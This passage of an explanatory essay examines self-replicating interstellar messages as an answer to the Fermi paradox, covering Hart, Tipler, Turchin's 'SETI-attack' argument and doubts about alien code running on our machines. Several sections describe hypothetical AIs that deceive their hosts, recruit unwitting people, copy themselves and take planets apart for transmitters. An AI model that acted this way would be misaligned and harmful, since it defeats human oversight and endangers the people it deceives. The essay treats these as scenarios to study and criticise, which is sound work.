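# Self-Replicating Messages Between Civilizations and the Fermi Paradox

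## The Fermi paradox and the idea of a message that copies itself

A self-replicating message is a signal between star systems that leads recipients who act on it to transmit more copies. Nobody has detected one, or any other message from beyond the Solar System. Physicists, computer scientists and novelists have discussed the idea since the 1960s, both as a possible danger of listening for signals from other stars and as a possible reason we have heard nothing.

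*Pluribus and the Alien Trojan Horse* (Cooper, 2026) retells the plot of the television series *Pluribus*, in which radio astronomers in New Mexico pick up a repeating 78-second signal from Kepler-22, a star 600 light-years away. The signal contains a recipe for an RNA virus. Scientists make the virus, it escapes from their laboratory, and it joins everyone on Earth into a single mind, apart from 13 people who are immune. If this mind then built a transmitter and beamed the same recipe at other stars where astronomers were listening, the cycle could repeat without any interstellar travel, even if the original senders were long dead. Humanity would have become a *host*, a civilization whose resources go into copying and sending a message. The recipe is the *payload*, the part of a message that acts once somebody runs it, builds it or believes it.

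### The Fermi paradox

The Milky Way has 200 to 400 billion stars, and many are much older than the Sun. If life and intelligence arise easily, other civilizations should be common, and some should have had a very long head start. Yet there is no sign of any. This conflict is called the Fermi paradox, after the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" over lunch at Los Alamos in 1950. According to Universe Today's *Beyond “Fermi’s Paradox” II*, Fermi only raised the question, and he supposed that travel between stars might not be feasible or that travellers had never found Earth. Twenty-five years later, the astronomer Michael Hart argued that nobody else exists.

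Hart (1975), in *An Explanation for the Absence of Extraterrestrials on Earth*, began with the observation that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, which he called Fact A. He then estimated how long one species would take to spread through the Galaxy. He assumed that it sends expeditions at a tenth of the speed of light to the 100 nearest stars, all within about 20 light-years, and that each colony later sends expeditions of its own. Without pauses between voyages, the species would spread across most of the Galaxy in 650,000 years. If the colonists wait between voyages for about as long as a voyage takes, the time roughly doubles. Hart allowed 2 million years, while the Galaxy is about 10 billion years old. If others exist but simply haven't reached us yet, the first travelling species would have to have taken some 5,000 of these intervals to appear, and we would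 have to have appeared less than one interval later.

He also checked that the ships were feasible. If a fusion rocket turns a third of its nuclear energy into motion, it needs about nine times its own weight in fuel to reach a tenth of the speed of light and slow down again. That amount is large but not absurd, and hydrogen is plentiful.

The conclusion depends little on the speed, since a frontier moving a hundred times more slowly would need 65 million years, still under 1 percent of the Galaxy's age. It depends much more on the assumption that colonies go on founding colonies, and most rival explanations offer reasons to doubt that. Perhaps advanced beings prefer contemplation to travel, destroy themselves soon after discovering atomic energy, or keep Earth as a wildlife preserve. Hart replied that any such explanation must hold for every civilization at every stage of its history. A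 cause that keeps 90 percent of them at home fails, because the other 10 percent would be here. He also complained that nobody had proposed a way to test any of these explanations.

In 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler replaced the colonists with machines, probes that build copies of themselves from the material they find at each star. The argument then no longer depends on a crew's lifespan or its willingness to continue. Centauri Dreams' *The Intergalactic Fermi Problem* (2026) describes a recent extension by the astronomer David Kipping, who let the probes cross from galaxy to galaxy. If they travelled at a tenth of the speed of light and the first were launched 7.3 billion years after the Big Bang, half of all galaxies would be full by now if one galaxy in 240,000 had started the process. Kipping calls the spread an "infection" only in a mathematical sense. His model describes an expanding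 front without specifying a mechanism, and it doesn't require anyone to receive or decode anything. The model also does not address whether anyone can build a probe that survives such a trip and still copies itself reliably.

"No sign of anyone" covers several absences. There are no visitors or settlers on Earth, which is Hart's Fact A, and nobody has found a probe in the Solar System. There are no confirmed radio or laser signals. Astronomers have also found no engineering on the scale of stars or galaxies, such as Dyson spheres, which are swarms of material that enclose a star to capture its light. *Challenges of “cosmic archaeology” searches for ETI* (Carrigan, 2006) points out that a search for such structures does not depend on anybody choosing to transmit. Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2015) reports that the G-HAT survey looked for civilizations that use the energy of all the stars in their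 galaxy and found none. An explanation of one absence may not explain another. A species could broadcast without ever leaving home, or fill its galaxy with machines without sending messages to other species. So if self-replicating messages are proposed as the answer to the Fermi paradox, it matters which absence they are meant to explain.

### Listening and sending

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, looks for signals or other traces of other civilizations without sending messages. The astronomer Frank Drake ran the first radio search, Project Ozma, in 1960. METI means deliberately sending messages to possible extraterrestrial civilizations, and people have done this a number of times. A civilization that sends messages reveals its existence and position. One that only listens avoids this, but it takes in content composed by somebody else, and a self-replicating message would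 act through that content.

Humans have already put a program into an interstellar message. The 2003 Cosmic Call transmission included the software for Ella, a chatbot that plays blackjack, tells jokes and recites poems (Oberhaus 2019, *Hitting the Books*). It will reach the star HIP 4872 in 2036. Ella poses no threat to anyone there, because the message includes no primer for Ella's programming language, so the recipients probably couldn't run the program, and nothing in the code would make them send it on.

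### Four kinds of harmful content

A computer virus exploits a flaw in the receiving machine and can run without the owner's consent. This version of the idea is the one that gets into newspapers, and it is the least plausible. The computer scientist Amos objected in *Little green hackers* (2005) that a virus must be in a form the target computer can execute, and that something then has to execute it. Senders hundreds of light-years away have never seen our processors. A reader commenting on Centauri Dreams' *The Ultimate SETI Signal* (2006) argued that if a signal did infect our computers, that would be strong evidence that it had not come from extraterrestrials.

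The same reader thought a Trojan horse much more coherent. A Trojan horse is a harmful program that the receiver chooses to run because it looks useful. It exploits the receiver's judgement rather than a flaw in their software, and the senders don't need to know anything about our machines. They describe a simple computer of their own design, and we build or simulate it and run their program on it, hoping for cures or new physics.

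In other cases the message is a blueprint for a dangerous physical object, such as a device or an organism. The RNA recipe in *Pluribus* is one example. Another is in the film *Species* (1995), in which aliens first send instructions for making limitless fuel and then a sequence of alien DNA with directions for combining it with ours. Blueprints for organisms have a version of the virus problem. Cooper notes that viruses on Earth are closely fitted to the hosts they evolved alongside, so a pathogen designed by strangers would probably not affect us. Machines avoid this problem because they only need the laws of physics to be the same here as where they were designed.

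An idea can also spread through minds, without any computer or laboratory. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI and Altruism* (2020), the science writer Keith Cooper doubts that aliens would have much reason to transmit, with the possible exception of broadcasting a religious gospel to convert us. SETI Institute's *scientists say space aliens could hack our planet* discusses the related worry that a message could bring down a culture instead of stealing passwords. An idea would have to survive translation and appeal to minds unfamiliar to its senders. On Earth, though, creeds that tell converts to preach have spread well across very different societies.

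Real cases might mix these. A program that people run voluntarily could print out a blueprint, or argue for a creed.

### What makes a message replicate

Any of the four could do its damage only once. To replicate, the payload must also get the host to retransmit the message, complete enough that the next receiver can understand it and act on it. A program might do this by taking control of factories and building transmitters. Believers might do it because their faith requires it. Astronomy magazine (2016) described a virus's logic as a loop (find a host, infect it, reproduce with its resources, repeat) and imagined interstellar machines that run the same loop on raw materials. A self-replicating message follows this loop with civilizations as its hosts.

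A message can count as self-replicating whether or not it harms its host. Brad Ideas' *Can we run an Alien AI?* describes an AI that broadcasts itself at the speed of light, hoping other creatures will run it, and then uses their resources to build more computers and transmitters. As it spreads, it might bring the host culture wonderful benefits or discard the host.

A message that only destroys its recipients does not copy itself. Alexey Turchin's *The Global Catastrophic Risks of Finding Extraterrestrial AI Message During SETI* gives the example of aliens who tell us that rapidly compressing 10 kilograms of plutonium will yield a new source of energy, when in fact it will wreck the planet. Anyone who follows the instructions dies before sending anything. The original transmitter can kill more civilizations, but it remains the only transmitter, so the killing ends when it fails.

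Epidemiologists describe the difference with the reproduction number, R, which here means the average number of new hosts that one host infects. The plutonium message has an R of zero because the civilizations it kills do not pass it on. A message keeps spreading only while R is above one. At R = 2, a single host leads to 1,024 new hosts in the tenth generation.

A message can kill its host and still spread, provided that transmitters are built either before or after the host dies. In a comment on Schneier's *Malware from Space* (2018), a reader recalls a John Barnes story, with Fermi's name in its title, in which an organism reconstructed from a message eats its makers and their biosphere, then mindlessly builds transmitters to send the signal on.

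### Where the idea came from

The idea appeared first in fiction. In 1961 the BBC broadcast *A for Andromeda*, by the astronomer Fred Hoyle and John Elliot, in which scientists receive a radio message from the Andromeda galaxy with instructions for building an advanced computer. Once built, the computer gives them instructions for making a living being, a young woman whom it controls and uses to try to take over humanity. The characters are suspicious from early on, but in Turchin's account their greed for the technology outweighs their suspicion until they finally destroy the machine.

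Ten years later the story came up at a meeting in Byurakan, Armenia, where American and Soviet researchers discussed contact with other civilizations on 6–11 September 1971 (Byurakan Astrophysical Observatory, *Communication with Extraterrestrial Intelligence*). One Soviet delegate proposed sending a drawing of a cat, with the signal's frequency, timing and intensity standing for the three dimensions of space. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, replied that "there is one area in which we can send the cat itself", explained that he meant transmitting computers, and cited *A for Andromeda*. According to Oberhaus (2019), in *The Strangest Ways We've Said Hello to the Universe*, Minsky reasoned that a picture may arrive distorted, whereas a computer's design depends on which parts connect, and a stretched or skewed diagram still shows those connections. Oberhaus adds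 that the "cat" could be a simulation, or a genome from which the recipients might grow a living animal.

People now sometimes quote the remark as a warning. In Edge's *Interstellar Viruses*, the historian George Dyson presents it that way and dates it to 1970. That date doesn't match the conference dates, and the context indicates that Minsky was suggesting something for humans to send. But Dyson saw what could happen if another civilization acted on the suggestion. Digital life could transmit itself, and the laboratories that intercepted it would eagerly copy it, try to decode it, and end up giving it local resources, much as a cell does for a virus.

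The roboticist Hans Moravec had described the whole cycle in *Mind Children* (1988). In Turchin's summary, humans download an artificial intelligence from space, and it promises its new owner great opportunities. It deceives its hosts, makes millions of copies of itself, destroys the hosts, and uses the planet's resources to send "child" copies to other worlds.

Richard Carrigan, a Fermilab physicist who had co-written a novel on the theme in 1970, introduced the idea to the SETI literature in *The Ultimate Hacker* (2004) and a second paper in 2006, urging astronomers to decontaminate signals before reading them. The SETI League publicized a rebuttal arguing that these fears were unfounded. In 2018 Turchin named the self-copying version SETI-attack and argued that such messages would outnumber all others. The idea began on television with Hoyle and Elliot and has returned there in *Pluribus*.

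The idea is appealing partly because it seems to get around Hart's objection. Separate civilizations are unlikely to all make the same choice, but a message that spread from one of them could impose the same fate on many. For this to happen outside fiction, a working payload would have to cross interstellar distances to receivers its senders know nothing about, and each host would have to pass it on to more than one other. Could such a message spread at all? If so, would it explain the silence, given that every new host is also a new transmitter? And would a civilization be any safer if it kept silent itself?

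## The case that self-replicating messages would outnumber all others

People who fear these messages usually argue from numbers, not from an assumption that aliens are wicked. A message that makes its receivers pass it on will in time have more transmitters than one that doesn't, so any civilization that picks up a signal should expect it to be self-replicating. Hans Moravec and George Dyson described the mechanism, and Alexey Turchin tried to quantify it.

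### Life that travels as a signal

Turchin compares the parasitic AI in Moravec's *Mind Children* (1988) to a digger wasp, which paralyses other insects and leaves them as food for its young.

Moravec also imagined a much simpler message, which Turchin quotes in *The Risks Connected with Possibility of Finding Alien AI Code During SETI*, a draft of his 2018 paper. It orders whoever decodes it to "broadcast me in at least ten thousand directions with ten million watts of power", and then adds "Or else." The message contains no program or gift, and the threat is unexplained. It could still spread. A failed copy wastes only electricity, and if each civilization that obeys sends copies in 10,000 directions, the reproduction number stays above one as long as more than one copy in 10,000 reaches another civilization that obeys.

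In his essay for Edge, Dyson made this tolerance for failure part of a general argument about life. He reasoned that, whatever forms life has taken elsewhere, the most widespread will be those best at lasting through time, adapting to new surroundings and crossing interstellar space undamaged. An organism that spends even part of its life cycle as digital information can travel at the speed of light, and sending it takes so few resources that it can tolerate an extremely low chance of reaching a place where it can grow. All it needs at the other end is a host that has discovered general-purpose computing. Dyson relied on Alan Turing and John von Neumann, who showed how a machine can translate a coded sequence into a working structure. He thought this ability might be the closest thing to a common denominator among intelligences that run on different hardware. Astronomy applied the same logic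 to physical machines, arguing that whichever kind reproduces most will fill the galaxies.

Dyson raised the idea with the physicist Edward Teller over lunch at Stanford, fifty years after Fermi's lunch at Los Alamos. He suggested that digital life might already be here, and that perhaps von Neumann and his fellow Hungarians had got us to build computers so that it would have a home. Teller advised him to write a science fiction book about it.

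In the same conversation, Dyson said that nobody should look for an intelligible signal, because efficient communication looks like noise to outsiders. That may be true of civilizations that already know each other, but it is hard to reconcile with his essay. Laboratories copy and decode only what they notice, so a digital organism that looked like noise would not be copied. Its senders would have to give up efficiency to make it noticeable.

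### What the message would contain

Turchin's 2018 paper rests on two premises. The first is that AI is possible as an ordinary computer program small enough to transmit. The program must outplay people in several kinds of contest and have superhuman skill in astrophysics, electronics, computer science and game theory, but it doesn't have to be conscious or pass for human in conversation. The second is that civilizations exist close enough to send us large amounts of data but too far away to come in person. Turchin admits in the draft that these conditions are in tension. *Is SETI Downloading an AI an X-Risk?* (Turchin 2010) had put the suitable distance at between a thousand and a million light-years.

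The message would have five parts: a beacon, an introduction to the senders' language, bait, the design of a simple computer, and a program for that computer. Only the program is essential. The other parts are there so that people will notice, understand and run it.

The beacon could be a star surrounded by mirrors or shutters that open and close, making it blink every few minutes. Astronomers could see it from thousands of light-years away, and perhaps from hundreds of millions. When they looked more closely, they would find a weaker transmitter nearby, repeating a long string of ones and zeros. Turchin suggests sending 100 bits a second on a loop of up to a year, which leaves room for about 3 gigabits, though he rounds this down to one. The string begins with pictures, sent line by line as in early television. Photographs of transistors, capacitors and resistors appear beside symbols for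 them, on the assumption that anyone with a radio telescope will recognise the parts. The symbols are then used to draw a circuit diagram, and the receivers can simulate the circuit in software instead of building it. For now, this section assumes that strangers could follow this lesson and that the program fits in the message.

The recipients still need a reason to run the program. The senders might admit that it is an AI and call it a gift that will solve our medical and energy problems. They might offer whoever runs it power over everyone else. They might warn of an enemy and invite us into a "Galactic Alliance" whose members must build a certain installation, or tell us that joining a galactic internet requires a more powerful receiver with computers in it. In *Risks of downloading alien AI via SETI search*, an earlier version of the argument, Turchin also describes senders who pose as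 tireless researchers and ask us to create an AI that will study our world and report back. Or the message could look like private mail between two other civilizations, which we would decode without suspecting that it was meant for us. Turchin grants that any of these offers could be sincere.

That earlier version contains one more bait. The senders ask us to perform an experiment in a particle accelerator, presumably a fatal one, and to forward the message to the rest of the Galaxy before we switch the machine on. Adding the same request to forward first would turn even the plutonium recipe, which cannot spread on its own, into a chain letter that works without any AI.

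### Why somebody would run the program

Turchin expects most people to see the danger, but he thinks that if tens of thousands of people have the message, somebody will run it out of curiosity, even without bait. He gives no probabilities, but if 10,000 people each had an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of running it, the chance that nobody would run it is about 1 in 22,000. Even if each had only a 1 in 10,000 chance, the probability that somebody would run it is 63 percent.

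Rivalry between governments would make matters worse. If one country received a message from the direction of the Andromeda galaxy, others would hurry to build radio telescopes, get their own copies, and find an offer of omnipotence to anyone who cooperates. They couldn't tell whether the first country had accepted, and its promise not to run the program wouldn't reassure them. In the earlier version, its rivals treat such promises as a sign that it already has an advantage and wants to keep it. Each rival would then have a reason to run the program first. This is why Turchin considers the number of recipients more dangerous than the bait. He compares the mere news of a signal to the main secret of the atomic bomb, which was that a bomb would work.

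This is the most convincing part of the scenario, because it needs only ordinary human rivalry. But it assumes that many groups have the whole message. If one team held the only copy, the outcome would depend on that team's judgement.

Turchin also has to explain how running the program would lead to losing the planet. He relies on Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nick Bostrom, two writers on the dangers of AI, who argued that a sufficiently capable AI could deceive its keepers as easily as an adult deceives a child. It would earn money online, order components and recruit people who never learn whom they are working for. Once it had its own machinery, it could take the solar system apart for materials and build a transmitter like the one that had sent it.

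The trick works best on what Turchin calls a *naive civilization*, one that has radio telescopes and computers but no powerful AI of its own. In 2018 he counted Earth as one. What he calls "expert" civilizations have AI that would recognise the attack, and he thinks the naive stage may last only a few decades. He doesn't see a low success rate as a problem because, as he points out in his draft, a con man is happy to steal from one person in a hundred.

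### Ten million to one

To argue that dangerous messages would be common, Turchin compares the resources that hosts and healthy civilizations would devote to sending signals. Humanity spends less than a million dollars on METI, which he puts at about a hundred-millionth of its resources. That is about right for an annual figure, since the world economy produces roughly 100 trillion dollars a year. He doubts that more advanced civilizations would devote a much larger share, whereas a host would put most of its available energy into sending copies. He concludes that one host produces about ten million times as many signals as one healthy civilization. If the Galaxy held ten million healthy civilizations and a single host, a signal chosen at random would be as likely to come from the host as from all the others together.

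If a healthy civilization spends a share *h* of its resources on transmitting, and a host with the same total resources spends a share *i*, the host sends *i/h* times as much. With *h* at a hundred-millionth and *i* close to one, the ratio is close to 100 million, ten times the figure in the paper. The difference comes from the host's share, which the draft puts at "tens of per cents", like the share an organism spends on reproduction. A tenth divided by a hundred-millionth is ten million.

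The earlier version gave a ratio of only a million to one. Turchin had based it on what humanity spends on SETI, a few tens of millions of dollars, which he estimated to be about a millionth of its resources. But money spent on listening produces no signals, so he was right to replace that figure.

If there is one host among *N* healthy civilizations, the chance that a random signal comes from the host is *i*/(*i* + *Nh*). With *N* at ten million, the result depends heavily on the two shares:

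| Share a healthy civilization spends on sending | Share a host spends on sending | Healthy civilizations one host can match | Chance that a random signal comes from the host |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 million | nearly all | 100 million | 91% |
| 1 in 100 million | half | 50 million | 83% |
| 1 in 100 million | a tenth | 10 million | 50% |
| 1 in 100 million | a thousandth | 100,000 | 1% |
| 1 in a million | a tenth | 100,000 | 1% |
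| 1 in 10,000 | a tenth | 1,000 | 0.01% |

The share for healthy civilizations is the least certain input because it comes from one young species, but there are reasons to think it is low everywhere. In the Centauri Dreams dialogue, Keith Cooper notes that a message might take centuries or millennia to arrive, with no guarantee that anyone will hear it or answer, so a sender hoping for something in return has little reason to invest. Caution also lowers the share. In the earlier version of his argument, Turchin infers that any senders we hear are either unafraid to reveal their position or care more about sending than about their own safety.

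But the calculation needs the average, which a few unusual civilizations can change a great deal. Suppose that almost every healthy civilization uses a hundred-millionth of its resources for sending messages, while one in ten million devotes a tenth to broadcasting its encyclopaedia or religious teachings. That one civilization transmits as much as a host, and it doubles the total from healthy civilizations. Comparing the resources used for sending therefore can't, by itself, establish that most messages are dangerous. Unlike the unusual healthy civilization, however, a host also creates more hosts.

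Two other simplifications lead Turchin to understate his case. He assumes every civilization has the same income, although a host that had dismantled its planets to capture starlight would have vastly more energy than we do. He also counts signals sent and ignores their range. A signal weakens with the square of the distance, so a beacon ten million times as powerful could be detected from about 3,000 times as far away. It would cover some 30 billion times the volume of space, though that helps the host only if there are listeners in it.

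### One origin is enough

In both earlier texts, Turchin compares the effect of copying to an infection. If a million harmless viruses and one dangerous virus enter a body, there are soon trillions of copies of the dangerous one and still only a million of the others. In the same way, he argues, if one civilization out of billions starts a SETI-attack, the process may become unstoppable. The signal could reach us through several relays, so it could have originated anywhere within several billion light-years, a region that includes billions of galaxies. Defenders would get almost no warning, because the attack moves at nearly the speed of light. The only countermeasure Turchin allows is an AI at the receiving end acting as an antivirus.

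The argument holds only if each host infects more than one other on average. Even then, an outbreak that begins with one host can die out by chance. If infections occur at random, about 82 percent of such outbreaks die out when the average is 1.1, and about 20 percent do when it is 2.

A self-replicating message could arise without anyone intending it. Turchin imagines an innocent research project in which a program studies its hosts and transmits the findings home, until some mutation makes the process "cancerous". This would take less of a change than it may seem, because the program already has its hosts operate a transmitter. It would begin to spread if an error made it send itself to new stars along with its report. Turchin adds that viruses have appeared in biology, computer networks and culture, and that we don't ask what purpose nature had in producing them.

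*The Fermi Paradox, Self-Replicating Probes, and the Interstellar Transportation Bandwidth* (2011) rejects a similar fear about probes, which it traces to Carl Sagan and William Newman. It calls the fear a "biological bias" because it assumes that the machines of far more advanced beings would have the defects of ours. That is a fair point about the typical super-civilization, but the paper accepts the fear as reasonable for present human technology, and every advanced civilization was presumably at that level once. An accident requires only one civilization to be careless at that stage, and humans had already sent a chatbot towards another star by 2003.

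Turchin supposes that civilizations are typically about 100 million light-years apart and that the first appeared around 5 billion years ago. A message travelling at the speed of light would then have had time for 50 hops from one civilization to the next. The actual number would be lower, because every new host needs time to build its transmitter and the signal may have to wait at each stop until a naive civilization appears.

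Fifty rounds of copying would be enough for some natural selection if several such messages competed. A message that deceives more kinds of civilization leaves more copies, and so does one whose hosts build stronger transmitters. Any message that reached us would therefore probably be among the most effective. Turchin notes that this selection should also fill the sky with strong signals from many sources, and that we see no such signals.

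According to the draft, selection would also work against AIs that spare their hosts. A restrained AI might build one transmitter beyond the orbit of Pluto and leave its hosts alone. The hosts might later develop their own AI and weapons and destroy it. Even if they didn't, a rival that used all the matter and energy of a solar system would have a far stronger signal. In many diseases, a dead host stops spreading the infection, which puts some limit on how deadly the disease can become. That limit wouldn't apply here, because the transmitters can outlast the host.

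Turchin's numbers imply two very different densities of civilizations. Ten million civilizations in our Galaxy would be roughly 100 light-years apart. If the spacing is instead 100 million light-years, we are probably alone in the Galaxy, and a sphere 5 billion light-years in radius contains only about half a million civilizations. The budget argument still holds at that spacing, because one host that sends ten million times as much as a healthy civilization would send 20 times as much as half a million of them combined. The claim about one civilization in billions fails, however, because if only one in a billion would ever start an attack, the chance that any of half a million did so is about 0.05 percent. The chance would be higher if many civilizations had come and gone in each region, but Turchin doesn't say how many.

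### Who would send it, and why

Turchin lists several motives for deliberately starting a self-replicating message. The senders might want to explore, with the AI building research probes wherever somebody runs it. They might want to destroy all competitors while they are young, or to use up naive civilizations before a rival does. They might want a base ready for their own ships, which at half the speed of light would take twice as long as the signal to arrive. They might want immortality. At Carrigan's estimate of 2.5 gigabytes for one person's memory, an exabyte would hold 400 million people. One faction might act against the wishes of the rest, much as METI's supporters and opponents disagree on Earth. The message might also be a work of art, or have a purpose we couldn't understand. Similarly, the earlier version notes, aliens might not understand why Americans went to the Moon and planted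 a flag.

Some of these are reasons to send a message but not to make it replicate. For example, senders who want a base for starships need only one transmission and one victim. Exploration, immortality and the removal of rivals benefit more from relays, because every new host extends the senders' reach. According to the draft, the precise goal may not matter much, because expansion is useful for many goals, just as satellites are useful to astronomers, mapmakers and armies.

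Many people expect advanced civilizations to be benevolent. Nautilus describes "A Beacon in the Galaxy", a proposal by the physicist Jonathan Jiang and his colleagues for a new interstellar message. They suggest that long-lived technological species have probably learned to be cooperative and peace-loving, since otherwise they wouldn't have survived. The Nautilus article questions this because the idea comes from the experience of a species that has never left its planet. Turchin cites a similar view held by Alexander Panov, *exohumanism*, that most civilizations become more humane over time, both to their own members and to other forms of life.

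Turchin answers that a civilization can be peaceful internally without being kind to others. A fox's cells cooperate with one another, but the fox still eats mice. We do take care not to contaminate Mars, but he thinks we do it to protect future research, not out of concern for Martians. Christian missionaries meant well but destroyed traditional religions. A civilization could also harm us without being hostile. A reader of Centauri Dreams compared us to an ant colony on a building site, which the workers destroy even though they have nothing against ants.

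His main reply is that even if most civilizations are moral, one defector is enough. Hippke and Learned (2018) reason similarly in *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible*. If there are other civilizations, they expect some to be good and some bad, and a malicious message would be cheaper for the bad ones than a fleet of battleships.

This argument works against the claim that every other civilization must be kind. Hart argued the same way against explanations that cover most civilizations but not all. But the argument shows only that a single exception would be enough, not that one exists within range. *Estimating the prevalence of malicious extraterrestrial civilizations* (2022) treats the share of hostile civilizations as something we should estimate before sending messages to habitable planets, but this is difficult because we know of only one civilization.

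The exception would have to be capable as well as malicious. It would need an AI small enough to send and a transmitter that others would notice, and its message would have to succeed often enough to keep the reproduction number above one. Unlike Hart's travellers, who needed no cooperation from anyone they met, a self-replicating message can spread only if its recipients cooperate at every step.

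Other civilizations might also intervene. *There's No Place Like Home (in Our Own Solar System)* (2020) discusses whether a civilization that multiplied like a virus would burn itself out, and suggests that a network of probes might police the Galaxy and destroy anyone who settles even one other star. Such a network could silence a transmitter but couldn't recall signals already sent. A single well-meaning civilization could also broadcast warnings. Turchin's draft describes a scenario in which we receive several messages, each with a warning not to trust the others.

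Turchin doesn't think an attack is likely. In the earlier version he multiplied six guesses:

- 10 percent that anyone exists within radio range
- 90 percent that such an attack is technically feasible
- 50 percent that civilizations able to carry it out exist where their signals could have reached us
- 50 percent that we find the signal while we are still vulnerable
- 90 percent that the attack then succeeds
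- 80 percent that it kills everyone

The product is 1.6 percent, which he rounded to about 1 percent for this century and thought was accurate only to within a factor of ten. His first guess is the lowest because he thought we are probably alone in the visible universe. In 2018 he left the number out and wrote that the necessary conditions are not very likely to all be met.

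## Whether a message can carry a working program to an unknown receiver

Turchin's scenario assumes that unknown receivers can follow the lesson in the message and that an AI can fit inside it. Sceptics have disputed both assumptions, but many began with Richard Carrigan's suggestion that a signal could infect our computers without anyone's help, which was easier to dispute.

### A virus for a machine its author has never seen

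When Carrigan gave his warning, millions of home computers were analysing data from the Arecibo radio telescope for the SETI@home project. Some people argued that the peculiar logic and code of our computers would act as a firewall against any alien program. In *The Ultimate Hacker*, Carrigan doubted that this firewall was impenetrable and suggested ways to test it.

Programmers objected, according to Turchin's summary, that computers keep data and programs in separate regions of memory, and that nobody could guess the structure of a human programming language without having seen one. Schneier on Security's *A Science-Fiction Movie-Plot Threat* called the idea the most bizarre of its kind to date. The security company F-Secure pointed to the signal's travel time. If beings 25 light-years away had picked up our early television programmes and decided in 1980 to destroy us, their virus would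 have reached us in 2005 and would have had to suit computers that nobody on Earth had designed in 1980.

The separation between data and programs isn't perfect, however, and human hackers have often got around it with a buffer overflow. A program sets aside a fixed stretch of memory, the buffer, for incoming data. If it doesn't check the length of the input, a long input overwrites the adjacent memory. That memory may hold the return address, which determines where the processor continues when the current routine ends. An attacker who replaces this address with the location of their own data makes the processor run the data as a program.

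In *Testing the SETI-Hacker Hypothesis*, Leech estimated the odds of getting a program to run on an unknown receiver. Marcus Leech had been security area director of the Internet Engineering Task Force, according to SETI League's *Computer Security Expert Rejects Hacker Hypothesis* (2005). He generously assumed that the aliens know about buffer overflows and know that we use binary, eight-bit bytes and 32-bit addresses, and that the astronomers record every bit faithfully. The aliens still have to guess how the astronomers' software arranges its memory, which Leech put at one chance in 100 million. At 10 kilobytes a second, trying every arrangement would take between a month and a year and a half. They must also guess the right return address, at one chance in a billion. Both guesses must be right at once, so the odds are 1 in 10^17, and trying every combination would take 80 million years.

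Even then, the processor would only have jumped to the aliens' data, which must be a working program in an instruction set the aliens have never seen. Leech allowed 800 bytes for a virus that spreads and then destroys, and guessed that a billion different strings of that length would work. He put the odds for a single attempt at 1 in 10^2,008. He slightly overcounted the possible strings, and the correct figure is nearer 1 in 10^1,935, which is still negligible.

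Nearly all of that improbability comes from the senders not knowing our instruction set. If they had read our processor manuals, they would need to make only the first two guesses. Leech noted with amusement that we would owe our safety to "security through obscurity", a defence he and his colleagues normally despise.

Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute gave another reason not to worry in *Keeping watch for interstellar viruses*, a 2003 Space.com report copied on NBC News Clone. Radio searches average the incoming signal over seconds or minutes, which smooths away any detailed content. Searches for laser pulses might record a string of ones and zeros more easily. But the averaging protects us only until somebody finds a signal, because astronomers would then build equipment to read its content.

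### What the receiver contributes

Leech's odds don't apply to a Trojan horse, because its receivers translate the code and start it themselves. They might have a sensible reason to do so, which McConnell (2021) illustrates in *All Your Base Are Belong To Us!* with the Apollo 17 photograph of the whole Earth. The raw image is 27 megabytes. Lossless compression reduces it to 12.9 megabytes, and strong lossy compression reduces it to 0.4, a 66-fold saving that senders with a slow link would want. But compressed data looks like random digits, and the receivers would have almost no chance of guessing the method, so the senders would have to include a program that unpacks it. Carrigan expected the same. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* adds that unpacking could take billions of instructions, far too many to carry out by hand, so even astronomers who had resolved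 only to look at the pictures would need a computer to run the senders' program.

Sceptics reply that nobody sensible would run alien code without first translating it into something a person can read. That works for an unpacking program, which might be short enough for an engineer to understand and rewrite from scratch, but much less well for a large AI, since we don't fully understand how the ones we build work.

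### Symbols without a shared world

A more serious objection, which also applies to Trojan horses, is that receivers can't run a program they can't read. People who share no language can point at things they both see, but the senders of an interstellar message have only changes in a signal. Even if one short sentence denying the existence of God could destroy a typical civilization, the senders would still have to find a signal that conveyed that meaning to most of the civilizations that might receive it. A program would be harder to convey because it is much longer than a sentence and has many more places to go wrong.

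Researchers call this the incommensurability problem, according to *Decryption of Messages from Extraterrestrial Intelligence Using the Power of Social Media* (2017). Even on Earth, the same signal can mean different things to different listeners. *An Optimal, Universal and Agnostic Decoding Method for Message Reconstruction* (2023) gives the example of a whale that calls at 52 hertz. People who monitor the oceans pick up its calls, but other whales don't sense them.

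Our record of decoding animal calls is discouraging. McConnell's *Communicating With Aliens* (2021) describes how the biologist Con Slobodchikoff and his team decoded some prairie dog alarm calls. They recorded the calls as different predators approached, and walked through the colony in shirts of different colours. They found distinct calls for humans, coyotes and dogs, with modifiers for size, shape and whether a person carried a gun. This worked because they could match each call to an event. Statistical analysis suggests that whale and dolphin calls are sophisticated too, but when McConnell wrote, nobody had matched them to specific meanings. Receivers of an interstellar message would have no events to match it to.

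Unlike whales, senders who want strangers to understand them can design their message for that purpose, and McConnell thinks they would start with pictures. A digital picture is an array of numbers. To display it, the receivers need to guess little more than the number of bits per dot and dots per row, and they can try all the likely combinations. A planet then appears as a round shape on a black background. A picture of a nebula that both sides can see would let the receivers correct the colours. Turchin thinks pictures would be almost universal, because eyes have evolved independently 50 to 100 times on Earth. The senders can use the pictures to build up a vocabulary by attaching a number to each object shown.

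That vocabulary could include planets, atoms and machines, but McConnell doubts that it could convey sweetness, hunger or fear to beings who don't feel them. This is a problem for several of the baits in Turchin's scenario. An offer of alliance against a common enemy, for example, requires the receivers to understand enmity, promises and trust, while the program itself requires them to understand much less.

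### From counting to a program

In 1960 the mathematician Hans Freudenthal published Lincos, a language for talking to other civilizations that starts from arithmetic. Paul Fitzpatrick, then at MIT, went further with CosmicOS, a message that receivers are supposed to understand by running it. It uses only four basic symbols: 0, 1, and the equivalents of an opening and a closing bracket. McConnell's own proposal follows similar lines. A lesson of this kind could run as follows:

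1. The senders transmit many short statements. Two blocks of digits turn up equally often and always in the same order, so the receivers conclude that they are brackets marking where each statement begins and ends.
2. Some statements have the same number on both sides of an unknown symbol, such as 5 and 5 or 17 and 17. The symbol must mean "equals". A different symbol appears only between unequal numbers.
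3. Next come sums with one unknown symbol: 1 ? 1 = 2, 1 ? 2 = 3, 4 ? 0 = 4. The symbol must mean "plus". The senders teach subtraction, multiplication and division in the same way.
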